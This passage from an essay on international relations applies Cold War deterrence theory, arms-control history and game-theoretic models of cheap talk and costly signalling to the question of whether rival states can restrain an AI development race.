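If the states could locate the danger point to within ten steps, the first step into that range would add ten percentage points to the risk and raise each state's expected loss by 10, so neither would take it. The total danger is the same in both cases, but uncertainty spreads it over so many steps that no single step adds enough marginal risk to deter either state. A government could therefore sincerely warn that the race will end in disaster and still approve the next, more powerful system.

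A bad enough disaster can outweigh this effect. If each state lost 200 in the disaster, a state would lose 2 by taking a step, and both would stop. In the chip game, players facing a threshold somewhere between 100 and 200 would have had reason to cooperate if the loss had been more than €95 instead of €15. Uncertainty about the threshold is therefore a weaker objection when governments fear extinction than when they expect damage they could survive.

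Better science may not locate the danger point in time, since the surest way to find it is to approach it. Barrett and Dannenberg suggest that when the threat of natural disaster is too uncertain to deter countries, they should impose penalties of their own. They cite the Montreal Protocol, which uses trade restrictions as penalties to help protect the ozone layer. Rival states could similarly agree on a limit well below any plausible danger point and treat crossing it as a breach. Each would then know exactly what would bring a response from the other, even without knowing where the danger point lay.

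## What nuclear strategy teaches about rivals with a common danger

Unlike the players in these experiments, the United States and the Soviet Union were enemies, and for much of the Cold War each could have destroyed the other. They competed for four decades without fighting a nuclear war. Strategists who studied them asked how two states that both preferred peace might still end up at war, and what they could do together to prevent it.

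### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

A householder goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether two calculating governments could end up at war in the same way.

*The Strategy of Conflict* gives a version of the problem in which peace is worth 1 to each state. A state that attacks alone gets 0.5, its victim gets −0.5, and both get 0 if they attack at once. Both states like peace best, so this is an assurance game. But each sees some chance, *P*, that the other will attack anyway, because of an accident, an irrational leader or a hidden preference for war. Holding back is then worth (1 − *P*) − 0.5*P*, and attacking is worth 0.5(1 − *P*).

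| Chance that the rival attacks | Value of holding back | Value of attacking |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 80% | −0.2 | 0.1 |

Even a state that wants peace more than anything else does better to attack if it thinks its rival is likely enough to do so. The gain from surprise is too small to justify a war on its own, but it is enough when combined with serious doubt about the rival. If *h* is what a state gains by attacking alone, and also what its victim loses, the state does better to attack when the chance that its rival will attack is above 1 − *h*. This threshold falls from 50 per cent when *h* is 0.5 to 10 per cent when *h* is 0.9, so the larger the advantage from surprise, the less doubt is needed.

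One frightened government can start the war. If State 1 fears an attack enough to strike first, State 2 has to expect that strike and will attack too, no matter how peaceful it believed State 1 to be.

Schelling suspected that small fears would grow as each side worried about the other's worries, but he found that they do not between two calculating players who both know the basic risks. If each sees a 20 per cent chance of an irrational attack, neither has reason to strike first, and each can work out that the other has none either, so the danger stays at 20 per cent. War becomes certain once the danger is high enough to give either state reason to strike first.

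Each side's fear can still increase the other's if people act from nerves instead of calculation, or if they depend on imperfect warning systems. A radar operator may mistake a seagull for a bomber or a bomber for a seagull. A government that grows more afraid of attack will demand less evidence before it retaliates, which makes a war by false alarm more likely. Its rival then has more to fear and demands less evidence too. Both would be safer if they agreed to wait for better evidence, but neither could check what orders the other had given its officers. Schelling suggested improving the warning systems instead, and thought the richer side might sensibly pay for the poorer side's.

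### Forces that survive a first strike

The more reliable remedy is to make surprise useless. Suppose an attack surprises the victim with probability *Q*, and otherwise the victim strikes back in time and both states get 0. The threshold rises from 1 − *h* to 1 − *Qh*. In the example, cutting *Q* from 100 to 20 per cent raises the threshold from 50 to 90 per cent. If surprise never works, a state has no reason to attack as long as there is any chance that its rival will hold back. This is first-strike stability, in which neither side gains by attacking first, even in a crisis.

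Making surprise attacks less likely to succeed can restrain even states that would rather win a war than have peace. If *h* is 1.5 and surprise always works, each state attacks whatever it expects the other to do. If surprise works half the time, attacking alone is worth only 0.75, and peace is again the best outcome for both.

A state can even gain by giving up its ability to surprise its rival. Suppose State 1 sees a 60 per cent chance that State 2 will attack for no good reason. In the original example, State 1 gets 0.1 by holding back and 0.2 by attacking, so it attacks. State 2 foresees this and attacks as well, which leaves both with 0. If State 1 had no means of surprising State 2, it would get 0 by attacking and 0.1 by holding back, so it would hold back. Schelling compares the two states to partners who share a vault and do not trust each other. If one of them cannot afford a padlock,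 the other should buy it for him, since otherwise they cannot do business.

The balance between two nuclear states is stable only when each can destroy the other even after being attacked first. If each can do so only by attacking first, both have a reason to hurry. By this measure, 200 bombers that are safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 that each have a 10 per cent chance of surviving one. In the 1950s many people thought that nuclear weapons had already made war pointless, a view the physicist Robert Oppenheimer had summed up in the image of two scorpions in a bottle. RAND's *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, by the strategist Albert Wohlstetter, lists Winston Churchill among those who held it. Wohlstetter doubted that deterrence followed automatically once both sides could deliver nuclear weapons, and Schelling agreed with him.

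A weapon that can kill only civilians is less dangerous to peace than one accurate enough to destroy missiles, because it gives its owner no reason to strike first. Americans had reason to welcome Soviet missile submarines that they could not find. More missiles can also be safer than fewer. Suppose a state needs 100 surviving missiles to deter an attack, and each missile fired at its arsenal has an even chance of destroying one. If both sides have 200 missiles and the attacker fires one at each target, about 100 survive, which is enough to deter the attack. If both sides have only 100, about 50 survive, which is too few.

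| Missiles the defender has | Missiles an attacker needs to leave fewer than 100 | Attacker's missiles per defending missile |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | Just over 200 | 1 |
| 400 | More than 800 | 2 |
| 800 | More than 2,400 | 3 |

If a treaty allowed each side 200 missiles, a state that hid a few extra could threaten to disarm its rival, whereas under a limit of 800, a cheating state would have to hide at least 1,600 more to pose the same threat. Schelling warned that this calculation was too simple to justify an arms race. But it does show that an agreement should be judged by how much it reduces the advantage of striking first, which may depend little on how many weapons it removes.

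### Arms control as cooperation between enemies

Schelling and Morton Halperin developed these ideas in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). Their definition of arms control, which Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009) calls the most widely used, starts from the observation that the military relation between enemies "is not one of pure conflict and opposition". It lists three aims: avoiding a war that neither side wants, reducing the costs and risks of preparing for war, and limiting the violence if war comes. Disarmament is not one of these aims, and *The Future of Arms Control* adds that arms control need not even reduce the level of armament.

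In *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* (1991), Jervis recalled how strange it had seemed to speak of common interests with Moscow. Memories of McCarthyism were fresh, and anyone who did so risked looking soft on Communism. Even committed cold warriors accepted that the superpowers could negotiate about some things, but Schelling and Halperin made the bolder claim that the two sides had a common interest in military policy itself, where most people saw the sharpest conflict. They also held that arms control was part of a good defence policy, not an alternative to one.

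Donald Brennan, who edited another collection on the subject in 1961, proposed that an arms control agreement should reduce the hazards of existing policy by more than the risk it introduces. The same test would suit an AI agreement, which might slow a dangerous race but also give a dishonest rival time to catch up.

Jervis thought the theory had limits. He found it hard to name even one inadvertent war, meaning one in which both sides, just after it began, would have preferred to return to peace on the old terms. States mostly fight over territory, dominance or ideology. He also pointed out that the standard calculation neglects how much a state values continued peace. Suppose a state in Schelling's example expects to decline, so that peace is worth 0.6 to it instead of 1. It will then attack if it sees more than a 17 per cent chance that its rival will, compared with 50 per cent before.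 A government that expects to lose the AI race could likewise be dangerous even if it had little to gain from acting first.

### When one state's security threatens another

Schelling's problem is an extreme case of the security dilemma. Jervis argued in his 1978 article that the dilemma's severity depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage and whether states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones.

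| | States can tell the weapons apart | States cannot tell them apart |
|---|---|---|
| Defence has the advantage | A state can protect itself without alarming others | Arming alarms others somewhat, but all can be fairly secure |
| Attack has the advantage | Peaceful states can recognise each other, but aggression may succeed | A peaceful state has to arm like an aggressor |

Governments' beliefs about whether attack or defence has the advantage matter as much as the truth. Before 1914, they expected the next war to be short, cheap and favourable to whoever moved first. So they recruited allies in advance, reacted sharply to each other's armaments and felt pressure to attack as soon as war seemed likely. When war came, trenches and machine guns gave the defence an overwhelming advantage. Jervis writes that if the armies had known this beforehand, they would have rushed to their own trenches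 instead of the enemy's territory.

Nuclear weapons belong with strong defences in the table because, although no defence can stop them, the threat of retaliation has the same effect. Both sides can have secure forces at once, neither gains by striking first in a crisis, and neither has to match every weapon the other builds. In 1978 the United States was spending less than 1 per cent of its national income on deterring a direct attack.

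The second variable, whether states can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones, is harder to apply. The Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga said that a weapon is offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at". Jervis accepts that few weapons are useful only for attack, but thinks some, such as fortifications, are almost purely defensive. Where states can tell the difference, peaceful ones can identify each other and get early warning of an aggressor's plans.

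Jervis also argues that a state is best placed to cooperate when it can survive being cheated but would suffer badly if cooperation broke down altogether. The first condition lets it take a chance on its rival, and the second gives it a reason to keep the agreement going. States with large nuclear arsenals that can survive an attack come close to meeting both conditions.

### Using a shared risk as leverage

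A state can also use a common danger to threaten its rival. Nobody believes a passenger in a rowing boat who says, "Row, or I'll tip the boat over and drown us both." If he starts to rock the boat, his companion may well row, because the boat could now tip over whether or not he means it to. Schelling calls this a threat that leaves something to chance. He defines brinkmanship, which applies this kind of threat to war, as "the deliberate creation of a recognizable risk of war", and pictures the brink as a slope that grows steeper, where a person may slip despite every effort not to.

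Robert Powell, a political scientist, later built formal models of such contests, in which a state's resolve is the largest risk of disaster it would run to get its way. Suppose that each state would lose 100 in a disaster, and that the disputed prize is worth 10 to State 1 and 5 to State 2. State 1 will accept a risk of up to about 9 per cent, and State 2 up to about 5 per cent. State 1 can therefore make State 2 give way by creating a risk of 6 per cent.

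Now suppose the disaster would mean a loss of 1,000. The most risk State 1 will accept falls to about 1 per cent, and the most State 2 will accept falls to about 0.5 per cent. State 1 can still win by creating a risk of only 0.6 per cent. A worse disaster makes both states more cautious, but it does not protect the less determined one from pressure. In practice, neither knows exactly how much risk the other will accept, so both may keep raising the risk, believing the other is about to back down.

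The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 was partly like this. Both governments managed it with great care, and both feared that it would escape their control. According to Jervis, the loss of an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba convinced President Kennedy that the crisis could not go on. A local Soviet officer had shot the plane down against Moscow's wishes.

Brinkmanship complicates the case for reducing the risk of accidental war. The strategist Colin Gray objected that too much stability would undermine American strategy, which relied on the threat of nuclear war to protect Western Europe. Jervis replied that the threat would remain, since any fighting in Europe might escalate out of control. But he conceded that arms control could in theory work so well that leaders would come to think crises were safe and start more of them.

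The same logic could apply to a race to develop a dangerous technology. A government might refuse to slow down because it expected its more worried rival to make concessions. Jervis warns that a state that appears to have no choice but to cooperate invites its rival to demand a better deal. Public alarm about AI in only one country could therefore weaken that country's negotiating position, even if the alarm was justified.

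### Whether mutual vulnerability restrained the superpowers

The superpowers kept competing after they had secure arsenals, which suggests that those arsenals had not made further competition pointless. In *The Revolution that Failed* (2020), the political scientist Brendan Rittenhouse Green argues that the United States kept looking for an advantage, through more accurate missiles and better ways to track Soviet submarines. In his account, American leaders also used arms control to steer the competition towards technologies in which they were ahead.

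In *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* (2020), Keir Lieber and Daryl Press explain why such efforts could be rational. Secure forces are hard to build, and better sensors and more accurate weapons can make them vulnerable again. A government with a safe deterrent today cannot assume it will have one in 20 years. This is consistent with Schelling, who also held that technology could make secure forces vulnerable. But it means that the stability he described needs constant upkeep, and each side's upkeep may look threatening to the other.

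The historian Richard Pipes raised a different challenge in a 1977 essay in *Commentary*, arguing that the Soviet Union thought it could fight and win a nuclear war. He saw mutual deterrence as an American theory that Soviet commanders had never accepted. The argument for agreement depends on both governments believing in a common danger, and if Pipes was right, they did not share that belief.

Military doctrine is an uncertain guide to what political leaders believe, because officers have to plan for a war even if nobody expects to win it. There is also some evidence that Soviet leaders did not think they could win a nuclear war. During the Cuban crisis, as Jervis recounts, Khrushchev assured Kennedy that the Soviets were "of sound mind" and understood that they could not successfully attack the United States. In 1985 Reagan and Gorbachev declared together that a nuclear war could not be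 won. But the Soviet Union was much the weaker nuclear power during the Cuban crisis, and Gorbachev was a new kind of Soviet leader, so neither statement establishes what Soviet leaders believed in 1977.

Jervis argues more generally against those who wanted the ability to win. He says a state does not need to match its rival at every level of violence, because any war between nuclear powers might escalate, and fear of escalation deters both. But he admits that deterrence can fail if leaders believe the side with more warheads left wins, because they will then see a benefit in striking first, even if both countries would be ruined.

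The superpowers' record supports the idea that a common danger discourages states from using a weapon, but gives much less support to the idea that it stops them from building one. The superpowers accepted some limits, such as the 1972 treaty on missile defences, yet they built tens of thousands of warheads. They could do this for decades without catastrophe because a stored warhead destroys nothing. With advanced AI, much of the danger comes from building and running the system. An agreement to slow an AI race would therefore require restraint in building, which the superpowers found harder than restraint in use.

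### How far the lessons carry over to AI

Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, sees a close parallel between the Cold War rivalry and the one between the United States and China. Washington and Moscow agreed that a nuclear launch caused by a misunderstanding would be devastating, and both worked to prevent one. Werbach regards the safety of the most advanced AI systems as today's equivalent, since neither the United States nor China wants its systems to act in ways their makers did not intend. The parallel works well for accidents and misunderstandings, from which neither side gains, but it is weaker for the AI race itself.

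A disaster caused by uncontrolled AI could harm even a country that had held back, so Tan's formula does not depend on the disaster's size. Secure retaliatory forces have no direct counterpart here, because the threat of retaliation cannot deter an accident.

The danger from advanced AI is also harder for governments to foresee than the danger from nuclear weapons. After Hiroshima, governments knew what a nuclear weapon would do to a city. They disagree about whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe at all, and about how capable a system would have to be to cause one. Schelling's slope is a fair picture of this uncertainty, because nobody on it knows exactly how great the risk is. But both sides in a nuclear crisis know they are on the slope, and fear makes them careful, whereas an AI developer could be well down it without being alarmed.

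Judging a rival's intentions is also harder with AI than with nuclear weapons. A missile silo has no civilian use, whereas the same data centre can serve hospitals, advertisers and an army. Jervis notes that in the railway age, the lines that most alarmed governments were those with no commercial value, since only an attacker would want them. Data centres have great commercial value, so building one reveals little about a government's plans. Werbach argues that some of the most dangerous uses of AI, such as finding unknown flaws in an enemy's software, are also valuable to armies and spies, and that neither country is likely to give them up.

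The case for restraint also depends on whether a state could survive its rival getting ahead. When American officials debated whether to rush the hydrogen bomb, Jervis reports, opponents of a crash programme thought the country was secure enough to let the Soviets get ahead. Supporters replied that if the Soviets did, "catastrophe becomes all but certain". The Soviet Union tested its own hydrogen bomb within a few years of the first American test in 1952, and neither side gained lasting control over the other. A country can survive being behind because it needs only enough warheads to retaliate, however many its rival has.

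Coming second in an AI race would be far worse if AI gave the winner the power to disarm everyone else. If nuclear deterrents could withstand even very advanced AI, as James Fearon expects, the loser could still protect itself. Schelling's padlock suggests a policy for that case. A state ahead in AI could promise not to use it against its rival's submarines and missiles, and could help make them harder to attack. The rival would then have less to fear from being behind, and less reason to race. But the promise would be hard to verify, and the leading state would be giving up a real military advantage.

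CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023), which draws on three historical cases, finds that great powers are more likely to cooperate on nuclear matters under three conditions: policymakers do not think relative material gains matter, they take a long view, and cheating is hard to hide. An AI slowdown would not easily meet the first condition, because both governments see AI as a source of relative power, or the third, because software is easier to hide than missiles. A line for reporting incidents would meet both much more easily.

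### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes a form of deterrence for AI called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded, perhaps by a cyberattack or, in the extreme, by attacking its data centres. No state would try, because each would expect this response. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think something like this balance already exists, and they want governments to make it safer, for instance by agreeing on what would provoke a response and building data centres far from cities.

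In the RAND model, the shared loss cannot deter a state from racing when its rival is racing. The proposed sabotage could, because it would target the state that races. In the earlier example with a shared loss of 1, a state gains 0.6 by racing against a rival that holds back. Sabotage that reduced the racer's payoff by 2 would cancel this gain if it were 30 per cent likely. If the rival were also racing, the gain would be 1.6, and sabotage would have to be 80 per cent likely to cancel it.

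But sabotage differs from nuclear retaliation in its timing, which matters for stability. Retaliation comes after an attack, so a state with secure forces can wait until it is sure. Sabotage works only if it comes before the rival's project succeeds. A government may be too late if it waits for proof, but if it acts on suspicion it may attack a harmless project. This is closer to the case of the armed burglar than to that of two states with secure submarines. Each side would also have an incentive to hide and protect its data centres, which would make the other more suspicious.

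Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND have questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence. The target of the sabotage might treat it as an act of war and might have nuclear weapons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count preventive war among the main risks of a race to AGI, particularly if the leading state cannot convincingly promise not to use its AI to dominate others. They do not rule out deterrence, and think carefully designed measures might be safer than racing.

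If a government could tell early which of its rival's projects were dangerous, it would have time to protest, negotiate or impose lesser penalties before it considered sabotage. But governments with that much information could also monitor an agreement to hold back, which would give them most of the same protection without the risk of war.

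## What talks between rivals can change

A government that would hold back if its rival did the same has to judge how likely the rival is to do so. Most talk between rivals is what game theorists call cheap talk, statements that require no sacrifice and bind no one. Whether it can support restraint depends on how confident a government needs to be that its rival will hold back, and on whether talk can make it that confident.

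### How much confidence restraint needs

The RAND model gives an exact answer to the first of these. Let *q* be the chance, in a state's own estimate, that its rival will hold back. If the rival does hold back, a state gains *c* − *T* by holding back too, because it avoids the shared loss but gives up the advantage of racing alone. If the rival races, holding back costs the state *T* and avoids nothing. On average, holding back is better than racing by

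*q*(*c* − *T*) − (1 − *q*)*T* = *qc* − *T*

A state should therefore hold back if *q* is greater than *T*/*c*. A state that holds back always gives up *T*, but it avoids the loss *c* only if its rival also holds back. With *T* at 1.6, as in the earlier example, the threshold is as follows.

| Shared loss (*c*) | Confidence needed in the rival's restraint |
|---|---|
| 1 | No confidence is enough |
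| 3 | 53% |
| 8 | 20% |
| 16 | 10% |
| 160 | 1% |

A larger shared loss lowers the trust that restraint requires, but it never removes the need for some.

Reassurance changes a government's choice only if it raises confidence in the rival above the threshold for holding back. Suppose a summit raises each side's confidence in the other from 40 to 60 per cent. If *c* is 3, both switch from racing to holding back. If *c* is 16, they would have held back without the summit, and if *c* is 1, they race anyway. Negotiators can also lower the threshold by making second place more valuable. Raising its value from 2 to 8 cuts *T* to 0.4 and, with *c* at 3, lowers the confidence required from 53 to 13 per cent. A deal to share the technology's benefits might therefore achieve more than a promise of good behaviour, provided the states believed the deal would be honoured.

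Each government has to be confident enough that the other will hold back. If *c* is 3 and State 1 is 60 per cent sure that State 2 will hold back, but State 2 is only 40 per cent sure of State 1, State 2 will race, and State 1 will race too once it works this out. Abraham and colleagues conclude that a common interest in restraint will not produce cooperation unless the two countries can share information and verify each other's commitments.

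### A promise that any state would make

Robert Aumann argued in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990) that a promise of restraint may convey no information. In his example, each player gets 9 if both hold back and 7 if both race. A player who races alone gets 8, and the other gets nothing. This is an assurance game, but a player should hold back only if the other is more than 87.5 per cent likely to do so.

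Each player wants the other to hold back, whether it intends to hold back or race itself. The other's restraint raises its payoff from 0 to 9 if it holds back, and from 7 to 8 if it races. A player with either intention would therefore promise restraint, so a listener could not tell from the promise which one it had. In the RAND model, too, a state that races does better if its rival holds back. With *c* at 3, it gets 4.6 instead of 3.

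Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested the objection on 252 people in Barcelona. They played ten rounds in pairs, changing partners each round. In most versions, one member of each pair could tell the other in writing what he or she intended to do. Charness used three sets of payoffs for the assurance game, including Aumann's multiplied by ten, and a prisoner's dilemma for comparison.

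| Game | Messages that promised cooperation | Pairs in which both cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| Assurance game, no messages | – | 16% |
| Assurance game, message sent before choosing | 95% | 86% |
| Assurance game, message sent after choosing | 82% | 38% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, message sent before choosing | 79% | 2% |

Messages sent before the choice worked far better than Aumann's argument implies. Senders kept 94 per cent of their promises to cooperate, so receivers were right to believe them. Senders told the truth when they expected to be believed, because cooperating was then their own best choice. In the prisoner's dilemma, senders kept only about one promise in ten, so the written form alone did not make promises reliable.

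Whether the message came before or after the sender's choice affected how these players behaved, though it should make no difference to a calculating player. When receivers knew that the sender had already chosen, results varied widely between groups. In one group of six, players cooperated every time after a promise, and in another they did so only 7 per cent of the time. This is discouraging for rival states, because they often start talking after they have funded their programmes, and a promise made then resembles a message sent after the choice.

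Other experiments found smaller effects. Charness reports that Clark, Kay and Sefton let both players send messages in a similar game. Players promised to cooperate 81 per cent of the time but did so only 42 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent without messages. When Charness used the same payoffs but let only one player send messages, 84 per cent of pairs cooperated. He could not tell whether the difference came from the number of players sending messages, the written messages or the participants.

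### Separating the dangerous from the frightened

Unlike these players, governments do not know each other's payoffs. In *Arms Races and Negotiations*, Baliga and Sjöström (2004) ask what talks can do when each state is unsure how much its rival wants to arm. In their model, two states decide at the same time whether to build new weapons. Building has a cost, which may be financial, political or moral, and each state knows only its own cost. A state makes a small gain if it alone builds and suffers a large loss if only its rival builds.

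If a state's cost of building is lower than the small gain from building alone, it will build whatever its rival does. Such states may be very rare, but without talks they can make an arms race certain. Suppose a state's cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 8, a state left behind loses 10, and a state that builds alone gains 0.08. Then 1 per cent of possible states would always build.

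A state whose cost is only slightly above 0.08 will now build too, as insurance against that 1 per cent. This raises the share of states that build to 2.2 per cent, which gives others reason to build. The share rises to 3.8 per cent, then to 5.7 per cent, and eventually every state builds. Schelling had found that small fears do not grow this way between calculating players who both know the basic risks. They grow here because neither state knows its rival's cost of building. Baliga and Sjöström show that the process needs a good deal of uncertainty on both sides, and that it cannot start if everyone knows what one of the two states wants.

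Each state can now send a message, "Dove" or "Hawk", before it decides whether to arm. Baliga and Sjöström find an equilibrium in which Aumann's objection does not apply, because some states send "Hawk" even though every state wants its rival to stay unarmed.

- Very tough states have the lowest costs and include those that would always build. They say "Dove" because this gives them the best chance of facing an unarmed rival, and then they build.
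- Fairly tough states have slightly higher costs. They mainly want to match whatever the rival does, and they say "Hawk".
- Normal states, which are by far the most common when the gain from building alone is small, say "Dove" and mean it.

If both states say "Hawk", neither builds weapons, because each has learned that the other is willing to hold back if its rival does. If one says "Hawk" and the other "Dove", both build. If both say "Dove", normal states hold back and very tough ones build. Saying "Hawk" therefore often leads to an arms race, but it removes doubt about what the rival will do, and fairly tough states value that certainty most.

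Their honesty stops the fear from spreading. After two dovish messages, a normal state knows that its rival is not fairly tough. The rival could still be very tough, but that is unlikely, and building costs a normal state too much for it to arm against such a small risk. Solving the model's equations with the costs above gives the following results.

| Chance that a given state would always build | Neither builds | One builds alone | Both build |
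|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 65% | 22% | 13% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 86% | 10% | 4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 4% | 1% |

Without messages, both states would build in every row. Talk nearly eliminates the race when states that would always build are rare enough, but it also lets a very tough state exploit a normal one. Baliga and Sjöström prove that any equilibrium based on talk alone allows this exploitation unless it makes an arms race certain. They give the Anglo-German naval agreement of 1935 as an example. It limited Germany's fleet to 35 per cent of Britain's, and Hitler signed it without intending to respect it.

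The model also has equilibria in which talk has less effect, including one in which both sides ignore every message. The good result also depends on the gain from building alone being small. If most governments thought that winning an AI race would bring lasting dominance, most would be like the state that always builds, and their promises would be as empty as those in Charness's prisoner's dilemma.

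### Doubts about the technology itself

Two governments may also be unsure about something that affects them equally, such as how much a first strike would achieve or how dangerous advanced AI is. *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma* (Acharya and Ramsay, 2013) studies a case like this, in which each state receives slightly inaccurate information about whether the two are in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. Both may correctly conclude that it is an assurance game, and each may be sure that the other has too. But somewhere further along this chain of beliefs about beliefs, one state cannot be sure what the other thinks it thinks, and that doubt is enough to make both race.

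Messages often fail to help in this model. If only one state can speak, talk fails however many messages it can choose from, as long as the number is finite. If both can speak but each has only two messages, talk still fails when a state whose rival holds back does only slightly better by holding back too than by racing. Acharya and Ramsay attribute the contrast with Baliga and Sjöström's model to the states' preferences. In the earlier model, some states care more about matching their rival than about disarming it, which gives them a reason to speak honestly. In Acharya and Ramsay's model, states differ in their information but not in this preference, so those that intend to race have too much reason to imitate the others.

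This result holds only when racing is the safer choice for a state that thinks its rival is equally likely to race or hold back. In the RAND model, racing is safer when the threshold *T*/*c* is above one half. If *T* is 1.6, the result applies when the shared loss *c* is 3 but not when it is 16, because at 16 the states could cooperate even without talking. A large enough shared loss can therefore make cooperation possible despite doubts that diplomacy cannot settle.

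### Acts that a hostile state would avoid

In *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, Trager (2010) models crises in which a threatened state can back down or stand firm, but can also seek allies, build up its forces or strike first. In these crises, diplomatic statements can change what an adversary believes even when making them requires no sacrifice, plausibly because a government hesitates to sound hostile if doing so may turn others against it. A conciliatory government can provide stronger evidence through a costly signal, an act that a state with hostile intentions would lose too much by imitating.

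*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) sets out a model of such signals by the political scientist Andrew Kydd. A benign state gets 2 if both states cooperate and 1 if it exploits a cooperative rival. For a hostile state, these two payoffs are reversed. Either type gets −1 if its rival exploits it and 0 if neither state cooperates. In a single round, a benign state should cooperate only if it thinks its rival is more than 50 per cent likely to be benign.

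Suppose each state puts that chance at only 20 per cent, but they can first play a smaller round with every payoff halved. If the benign states cooperate in the small round, and go on to the large one only with a rival that also cooperated, the expected payoffs over both rounds are as follows.

| State | Cooperates in the small round | Does not cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Hostile | 0.1 | 0.2 |

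Benign and hostile states each do better by revealing which they are, so a benign state can recognise another. This works only if the first step is the right size. If the stakes in the first step were below 40 per cent of those in the main round, a hostile state would cooperate at first and cheat later. If they were above 67 per cent, even a benign state would not take the risk. When each side sees only a 10 per cent chance that the other is benign, the stakes must be between 20 and 25 per cent. The less the two sides trust each other, the smaller the first step must be and the narrower the range of stakes that works.

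Kydd argues that some suitable first step always exists, however deep the mistrust. When Yoder and Haynes tested the model in a laboratory, cooperative signals worked best at intermediate stakes, as predicted, but were less effective than predicted. Pairs of benign players often failed to cooperate, and low initial trust made cooperation much harder. Real leaders may also discount a signal that they ought to believe.

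Kydd applied his theory to Mikhail Gorbachev, who had to convince Americans that Soviet aims had changed. The Soviet Union had refused to agree to a treaty on medium-range missiles unless it was part of a package with strategic weapons and missile defence. Gorbachev dropped this condition in February 1987 and then agreed to give up the newly deployed SS-23 missile (National Security Archive, 2019). Under the treaty that he and Reagan signed in December, the Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States. Soviet troops then left Afghanistan, and in December 1988 Gorbachev announced large cuts to his conventional forces. Kydd argues that these acts persuaded American leaders where speeches had not.

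A rival explanation is that the Soviet economy could no longer support the competition. Forsberg (1999) considers such explanations in *Power, interests and trust* but argues that growing trust can explain how the Cold War ended. Historians also disagree about how much trust had developed, and *The End of the Cold War* uses the historical record to examine whether the two sides became confident of each other's intentions. If economic weakness forced the Soviet concessions, they revealed less about what Gorbachev wanted. They still reassured the West, because having fewer missiles and troops made the Soviet Union less able to attack.

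### Persuading a rival about missile defence

Arguments differ from promises because a listener can check them. A Soviet physicist did not have to trust an American to work out whether attackers could overwhelm a missile defence with extra warheads. Aumann's objection therefore does not apply to this kind of persuasion, although a government may still suspect a rival of arguing only for what suits it.

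In June 1967 President Lyndon Johnson met the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in Glassboro, New Jersey. The Soviet Union was building a missile defence around Moscow, and Johnson asked his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, to explain why this worried Washington. McNamara argued that the United States would respond by building more missiles to preserve its ability to retaliate, which would leave both countries less secure. Kosygin angrily rejected this argument and, by McNamara's account, said that defence was moral and attack immoral.

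Five years later, the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited each side to two defensive sites with 100 interceptors each. The Soviet position had clearly changed, but the reason is less clear. In those five years, the United States had started its own programme, which survived a Senate vote in 1969 only because the vice president broke a tie. Soviet leaders may have wanted to stop a competitor with better technology. Both sides had also learned how expensive and unreliable these defences were.

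Some of the credit may belong to the Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957 and brought together scientists from both blocs. American participants argued there against missile defence from the early 1960s, and some of their Soviet colleagues had access to senior officials. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista argues that such contacts helped change Soviet policy. Sceptics reply that Moscow chose which Soviet scientists could attend, and that it became seriously interested in limiting missile defence only when an American system looked likely.

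Both accounts could be partly right. The scientists' arguments may have given Soviet officials a reason to see limits as more than a concession, while the American programme gave them a reason to act. But the Soviet Union kept its defences around Moscow, so it had not fully accepted McNamara's view that such defences made everyone less safe. The case suggests that technical arguments can prepare a rival to accept a bargain, but it does not establish that the arguments would have been enough without one.

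### Messages in a crisis

During the Cuban missile crisis, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive. Partly to save time, Khrushchev announced on Moscow radio that he would withdraw the missiles. In 1963 the two governments set up a teleprinter hotline, which cut the delay to minutes and gave each leader a way to explain a military movement before the other misread it.

The hotline's first serious test was the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, Johnson used the hotline to tell Kosygin that American aircraft were on their way only to help it. An attacker could have had reason to lie about such a flight, but both leaders wanted to avoid a clash, and Soviet forces could watch where the aircraft went.

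Two days later, Kosygin used the same line to warn that the Soviet Union might take military action unless Israel stopped fighting. A fast channel can carry threats as easily as reassurance. No one can know whether the hotline prevented a war, because both leaders were already cautious, and Kennedy and Khrushchev had settled a more dangerous crisis without one. The safest conclusion is that it removed one possible cause of war, and neither side gave up much for it. It did nothing to slow the arms race, and the AI incident line that Washington and Beijing have discussed would have the same limit.

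### Rules for encounters at sea

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships often followed each other closely, crossed each other's paths and practised attacks. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet ships on two successive days in the Sea of Japan. Each captain in these encounters wanted the other to turn away, as in a game of chicken, but neither government wanted a battle.

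The American and Soviet navies negotiated the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which their governments signed in 1972. Ships had to keep clear of each other's formations, signal their intentions and refrain from simulated attacks. Naval officers met every year to review complaints. The agreement didn't limit the size of either fleet or where it could sail, so neither side gave up much by complying. Violations were also easy to notice, because the ships involved were usually within a few hundred metres of each other.

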